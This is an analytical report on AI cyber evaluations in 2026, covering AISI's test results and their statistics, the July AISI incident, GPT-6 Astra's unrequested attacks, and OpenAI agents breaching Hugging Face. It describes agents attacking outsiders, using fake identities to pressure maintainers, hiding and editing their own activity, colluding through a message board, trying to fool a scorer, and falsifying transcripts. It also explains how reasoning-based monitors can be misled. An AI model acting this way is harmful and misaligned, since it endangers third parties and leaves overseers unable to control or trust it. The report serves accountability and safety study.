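In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI observed that capability can jump substantially without a new model release.

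This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a single test before release. An outside tester had found that the model could not complete an industrial simulation, and the April system card treated this as a limit on the size of the advance. Within weeks, a model with the same name had completed one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the stronger checkpoint as the version that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first published results understated the capabilities of the model that people outside Anthropic were already using. A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, so evaluators need to test the version that customers will get and repeat the test when the developer replaces it.

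### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. By a standard statistical method, 3 successes out of 10 give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The interval for 6 out of 10 is about 26% to 88%, so the two overlap widely.

The difference between the checkpoints could therefore be partly luck. If both were equally good and their 20 attempts produced nine successes in total, the newer checkpoint would still get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The scores on The Last Ones are not enough by themselves to establish that the newer checkpoint was better. The evidence is stronger when combined with two other results: the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, and Epoch AI found a large gap between the two versions on other benchmarks.

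Ten failures would be just as hard to interpret, since a model that succeeds in 26% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. The average number of steps completed helps because it also counts progress in incomplete attempts, but it can understate a model's ability if one difficult step blocks later steps the model could complete.

### What made the result anomalous

A first success on a hard test may be expected, but AISI could call this result unusual because it had been measuring the pace of progress on a separate set of shorter hacking tasks.

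AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

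AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means 5.9-fold growth in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

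### Noise, elicitation or a real change

A model could land above the trend line by chance. Only six tasks in AISI's collection take eight hours or more, and few experts had attempted them, so a couple of tasks that happened to suit the new models could raise their time horizons a lot. The trend line is also based on few models, but when AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but it doesn't show whether the tasks are representative, because every model was tested on the same ones. Two companies' models exceeded the trend at about the same time, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both could have benefited from the same unrepresentative tasks.

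Better elicitation can produce the same pattern if evaluators give a new model better tools or a larger token budget than its predecessors had. To avoid this, AISI used a simple set of tools and the same token limit throughout. As a result, the trend understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which gain most from larger budgets. In The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

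The tests were also becoming too easy for these models. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Once a model passes every task, its time horizon could be slightly or far beyond the longest one, which takes 12 hours. AISI could therefore tell that the models were above the trend, but not precisely how far.

Anthropic had evidence that its models were improving faster in general ability, not only in hacking. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and compared its models' rate of improvement before and after a chosen date. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. The size of the acceleration is very uncertain because that range is wide and too few benchmarks are hard enough for the new model. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers,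 based on interviews with the people involved, but said it could not publish the details. Outsiders therefore have to take its word for the explanation, though it gave external reviewers more information.

Even if the change is real, it could be a single jump, with progress then continuing from a higher level at its old speed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Anthropic's general progress, raises the more worrying possibility that the speed itself has increased. Only results from later models can show which is right, and so far they are mixed. Anthropic found Mythos 5, released in June, only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which fits a single jump. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. But across the industry, models were still beating AISI's forecasts in December, when two OpenAI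 models completed the Zero Energy range, which is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview being an isolated surprise.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They argued that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

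Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead of that trend. The sceptics were partly right, because the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 and some comparisons had used that version. Other comparisons had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference.

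Epoch AI's result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was not simply on trend, but it applies mainly to exploit development because most of the benchmarks measure that. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability had also concerned Anthropic most. The model could both find separate flaws and turn them into complete attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, and it found one minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it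 was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools. A fair test would give old and new models the same code and budget.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of when to warn

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September, it declared that the model had reached that level. According to Nolan, OpenAI had classified a model as High, the level below, for the first time only in February.

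Anthropic had announced a capability that it could demonstrate with thousands of newly discovered flaws, although no threshold in its policy required a restriction. OpenAI had a defined threshold and warned that its model might have crossed it, though it was not yet ready to say that the model had.

Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer can seldom rule out a capability completely. The August statement was informative mainly because OpenAI had been willing to place earlier models at High, but the public could not tell from it whether the company thought Critical was a remote possibility or almost certain. A warning with a rough probability and a list of the remaining tests would have been much easier to act on.

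A simple calculation shows when a precautionary warning is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the harm from waiting for confirmation if it does, and C the cost of a false alarm if it does not. Warning early is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If waiting would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer should warn as soon as p exceeds 10%. Nobody knows the values of L and C for a model like Astra, but waiting for near-certainty makes sense only if a false alarm would do far more harm than delay.

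False alarms do cause harm. They may lead a developer to withhold a useful tool from defenders, and officials who hear too many of them may ignore the next one. Rivals and attackers also learn from a public warning what is possible. Because a claim of unprecedented danger implies unprecedented ability, some people will dismiss it as advertising, as some did with Mythos.

Waiting for confirmation gives a company time to check its results and arrange repairs, but defenders lose that time if nobody tells them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began, and by May AISI had found that a competitor's model could complete the same simulated attack, so even a few weeks' delay can matter. Developers can limit the risks of both waiting and announcing early by privately warning governments and key defenders while the evidence is still uncertain, then telling the public once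 they have confirmed the results. Anthropic did something close to this, but it would have worked better if CISA had received access as well as a briefing.

### Attacks that nobody requested

On 28 September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assigned task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A capability level does not cover this behaviour. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software or suppliers that the targets rely on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, were switched off during the runs.

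The results do not show how often the public version would behave this way, but it is troubling that Astra's rate was more than four times the other model's. Astra may have tried to exceed its task more often, or it may have succeeded more often when it tried. AISI would need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones to distinguish these explanations. Either would make the model more dangerous to leave unsupervised, and Mythos 5 had already taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in July.

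OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model can do when someone gives it a goal. A customer who knew only that Astra had reached this threshold would not know that the model might attack someone else's systems without being told to.

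## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests of July 2026

AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra drew on an incident in its own tests two months earlier. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI's account, published on 4 August, covered its own failure as well as the models' behaviour.

### A test with open internet access

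The exercise compared a new cyber range with one already in use. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models for the remaining 44.

Two deliberate settings, both standard in AISI's cyber tests, made the incident possible. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have the same access. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability. The agents ran inside virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out, but this isolation did not protect anyone the agents could reach online.

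AISI admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier generations of models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as they improved. Its own research had given some warning. According to AISI's summaries, an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name in the spring, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, a week before the alert, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The cheating showed that agents often departed from the approach their testers had planned, though it was very different from attacking an uninvolved third party.

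The task was also harder than AISI intended. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within its scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. A nearly impossible task may well push a model towards breaking rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

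### What the agents did

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. It also contacted real people directly to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent had singled out two developers because of coincidental matches with details of the test.

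The maintainer rejected the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

Agents in separate runs also helped one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts.

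AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. A more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer could have changed the result.

### The alert and the review

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

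AISI took up to three days to detect the unsanctioned activity, which began on Saturday 25 July; the alert came on Tuesday 28 July. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", which is a fair description only of what happened after the alert. Before AISI shut the agent down, another GitHub user had publicly called its code malicious. The accounts behind the code were fake, so that user had no obvious way of knowing that a government institute was running the agent.

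The alert came from general security monitoring, and the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran. A monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the agent sooner, perhaps when it first approached a real project. Detection also depended partly on luck. An agent triggered the alert by using a conspicuous type of connection, and the same actions over ordinary connections might not have triggered it.

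The alert led staff to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert analysis, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

AISI also began searching older evaluations for similar behaviour, and iTnews reported that the institute had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts. The search was necessary because, if nobody was watching the July evaluation as it ran, the lack of earlier alarms was weak evidence that earlier agents had stayed within bounds.

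### What 10 runs out of 122 can show

At the average rate of 8%, a ten-run test would have missed the behaviour 43% of the time if every run had been equally likely to show it. But the runs differed, most obviously in the model used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Chance that ten runs show none |
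|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | not estimated |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 43% |

Ten runs would probably have been enough to reveal the behaviour in Mythos 5, but not in GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not show it, but this is only limited reassurance because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model as prone to the behaviour as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without showing it about 12% of the time.

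If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to have a bad run, and the runs had been independent, Mythos 5 would have had at least nine of the ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real. But the runs were not fully independent. An agent that finds an account left by an earlier agent is in a different position from one that finds nothing, and the prompt was faulty in some runs and correct in others. The nine bad Mythos 5 runs may therefore amount to fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence, and the 21% rate is not a reliable guide to what a different test would find.

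The 43% is also only the chance that the behaviour does not occur, and evaluators can miss it when it does. In July, one run out of 122 led to an alarm. At that rate, a ten-run test would have raised an alarm only about 8% of the time. This figure is very rough, because it rests on a single alarm and AISI stopped all the runs afterwards, but it suggests that better monitoring would have helped more than a few extra runs.

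### Who learned of it, and when

Before going public, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done on its platform. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert.

Anthropic and OpenAI also knew by then. OpenAI published its own statement on the same day, and AISI said it was continuing to investigate with both companies. Telling GitHub before the public was sensible, since an earlier announcement could have led curious readers to malicious code that was still online. But the institute's public account gives no dates for any of these private notices, so it is hard to judge how quickly the people at risk were warned, especially those the agent had contacted, who had the strongest claim to a fast warning.

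AISI later published extracts from the transcripts but withheld the identities of the maintainer and the project, as well as the code name of the range. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an agreement for the follow-up investigation under which a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted ones. Withholding these details protects people who never agreed to take part in a test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how AISI classified the 19 actions or whether it was right that no harm resulted. Anthropic's matching count is some corroboration, but the company had its own reputation to consider.

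In August, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, although they were still working out its scope. By October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and other access. The review could be more convincing than AISI's or the developer's own account, because METR neither ran the test nor built the model.

According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, Anthropic said that AISI's test settings did not reflect its standard models and that the normal layers of protection were off. OpenAI said the conditions did not represent everyday use. In a statement quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, Anthropic also thanked the institute for its leadership and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely.

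AISI agreed that the configurations were not commercially available, which matters to customers but is less reassuring about the models themselves. A classifier can block an attack, but it does not remove the model's tendency to attempt one. Developers and evaluators also run powerful models internally with fewer restrictions, and both companies had similar incidents in tests that summer. AISI likewise warned that agents in research or privileged settings can cause harm even when nobody is trying to misuse them.

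### Changes to the institute's tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months after the incident. During the pause, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which made the suspended tests especially relevant. AISI could still test Astra in simulation. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had completed a first phase of security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.

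The institute had promised three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests, and in October it said it had made them:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Staff now have to justify giving agents access, which had previously been the default in cyber tests.
- It introduced monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It revised the design of its evaluations to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task. This includes checking that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

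Tighter internet controls would have prevented most of the July incident but made the tests somewhat less realistic. Clearer instructions would probably have helped too, but they are not a substitute for controls. In the September simulations, AISI rewrote the task to say that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

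Live monitoring also has a weakness, because a monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning can be misled when that reasoning is bad. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. The alarm on 28 July responded to network traffic, so it did not depend on the agent's explanation. AISI would be wise to keep that kind of alarm alongside any monitor that reads transcripts.

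### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a second inquiry, introduced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During the original test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had really misunderstood its situation, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by recreating the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers removed misleading terms such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. In some trials they let the model continue the task while a simulator supplied the results of its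 actions. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting preparation as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

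This is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding, because the model could give the right answer and still act against it. The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably using a form of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it carry on with the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use them. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

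The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish their tasks. Their evidence is indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. Another limitation is that the maintainer in the recreated test really was simulated, so a model that detected this would have been right to think it could harm nobody. The researchers believe this does not undermine their main findings on Mythos 5, but they excluded GPT-6 Astra from the main analysis of the recreated incident because it was too aware of the simulation.

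### Why newer models behaved better

To find out whether the July behaviour was isolated, the same researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
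| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model was well behaved. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so they might attack more often if it were easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

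Those three newer Anthropic models scored far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit better alignment while awareness has risen so much, though they do not claim that awareness explains all of the improvement. In 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The newer models did this much more often.

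The reasons the newer models gave for stopping are some evidence of better training, but a model that suspected it was being tested could give the same reasons. The recreated July incident also casts doubt on this evidence, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued an attack that was already under way, although they said when asked that it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never continued the attack, and the researchers think this may be partly because it was aware of being tested.

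Training may well have helped, but these results do not show that it solved the problem. A fairer comparison would need scenarios that the newer models do not recognise as alignment tests. Such scenarios are getting harder to build. In 89% of runs across the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

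## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Two weeks before AISI's incident, agents in OpenAI's cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike AISI, which learned what its agents had done from its own alarm, OpenAI learned of the attack nine days after it began, when its staff contacted Hugging Face about credentials they had found in the agents' files.

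### From the first alarms to the public reports

Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity by agents in a cyber test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software server, and takes the server offline. |
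| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by agents inside its own research systems. |
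| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes a public statement. |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research agree to investigate. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs. |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

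OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In May, agents in training started leaving one another messages on the internal server. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The staff who investigated the June alert came across the message board again. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. Communication inside the company failed before anyone had to decide whether to tell outsiders.

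OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also claimed that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company now knows what to look for, and in June its staff got an alert and let the test continue. A new rule more directly addresses the failure to stop after an alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

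### Why the victim disclosed first

Hugging Face could see the damage in its own systems, so it did not need to know who had caused it before warning people. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack and that the company was still checking whether it had affected customers' data. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model powered the agents, or even whether the model was a commercial service or one that anyone could download. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the attacker did, but commands seldom reveal which model wrote them.

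OpenAI, by contrast, held the agents' transcripts but did not suspect that there was a victim. The alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems and had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. If the agents had been less active during those six days, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what they had done.

Three matches between the two companies' records established the link on 20 July:

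- Credentials. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. When it contacted Hugging Face so that the credentials could be replaced, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack.
- A server name. The name of OpenAI's internal software server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- An outside account. Both companies had found the same account on a third company's storage service, where the agents kept stolen data and tools.

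Willison (2026) reconstructed this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. The matching credentials would have been weak evidence on their own, because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where anyone could have found them. The server name alone could have meant that an outsider was misusing OpenAI's server. Together, the three matches made any other explanation unlikely.

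OpenAI connected the attack to its agents nine days after the first break-in on 11 July. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, so a stricter reporting deadline would have made almost no difference. To notice sooner, OpenAI needed records that someone could search quickly. The transcripts it later gave investigators had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.

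### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses mainly on the week from 7 to 13 July.

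The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. In each task, a model must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a new message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

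Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI reported that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they mistakenly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and some began searching Hugging Face for records that might show how it worked.

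Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer. Earlier accounts gave a different motive. OpenAI (2026) stated in July that the models were seeking test solutions, and Hugging Face later agreed in a summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

The earlier accounts had some basis. The investigators had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The motive matters for prevention because storing answer keys somewhere safer can protect them but would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive whatever checks its work.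 OpenAI's August report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

The message board greatly increased participation in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

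One agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, so evaluators could not have learned how 1,200 agents would act together by testing ten separately, however carefully they read the transcripts.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 of about 1,300 cases, all apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts given to the investigators, or if OpenAI had not observed these changes. OpenAI should explain which is the case, because it now relies more heavily on monitoring agents' reasoning and actions.

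### How confident the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues checked how much of the activity their transcripts covered by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They found a likely author for 99, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure of about 95%. Most transcripts also had small gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

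The investigators were less sure about what the agents were thinking. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

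The message count is more reliable than the explanation of motive because simple text searches produced most of the count. The figure of about 700 attackers is between the two in reliability. It came from an AI classifier, but deciding whether an agent attacked Hugging Face is easier than deciding why.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models for their analysis.

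The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They started with about 80 transcripts, soon received about 200 more, and got the full contents of the message board late on the final day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

After the second visit, OpenAI checked the transcripts it had provided so far and found that they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some entries. This was one of the investigation's most important findings, and a report based on the original two days would have missed it.

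The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read the models' unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. But they could not question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely partly on the company's account of how it had selected that data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word. The investigators could say whether a deletion had removed something important, even if they could not describe what it was. They reported that no deletion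 had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text.

More troublingly, Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, and it is a good reason to give more weight to what they reported than to the absence of any particular criticism.

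### What a voluntary investigation could not settle

The investigators corrected OpenAI's account of the motive, discovered the falsified transcripts and checked whether they had nearly all the evidence. OpenAI might eventually have done all of this itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the results. The investigators' repeated requests for more data also exposed how incomplete the first selection had been.

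Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators suspected that an outside process had ended their runs, but they did not know what it was. Activity on the message board had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so it is unclear how far the attack would have gone if the agents that stopped on 12 July had kept running.

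Other questions were outside the agreed scope:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes worked
- what the agents did to OpenAI's systems after 13 July

The period chosen for the investigation left out the warnings in May, and the investigators did not assess how OpenAI had responded to the alerts in June and July. OpenAI has given the only public explanation of why it did not stop the agents earlier.

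METR had argued for a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, its proposal included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to an investigation close to the narrower kind.

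OpenAI's own review found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. This is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent a finding that reflects badly on it. OpenAI's claim that its new training and controls will solve the problem deserves less trust until someone outside the company has tested it.

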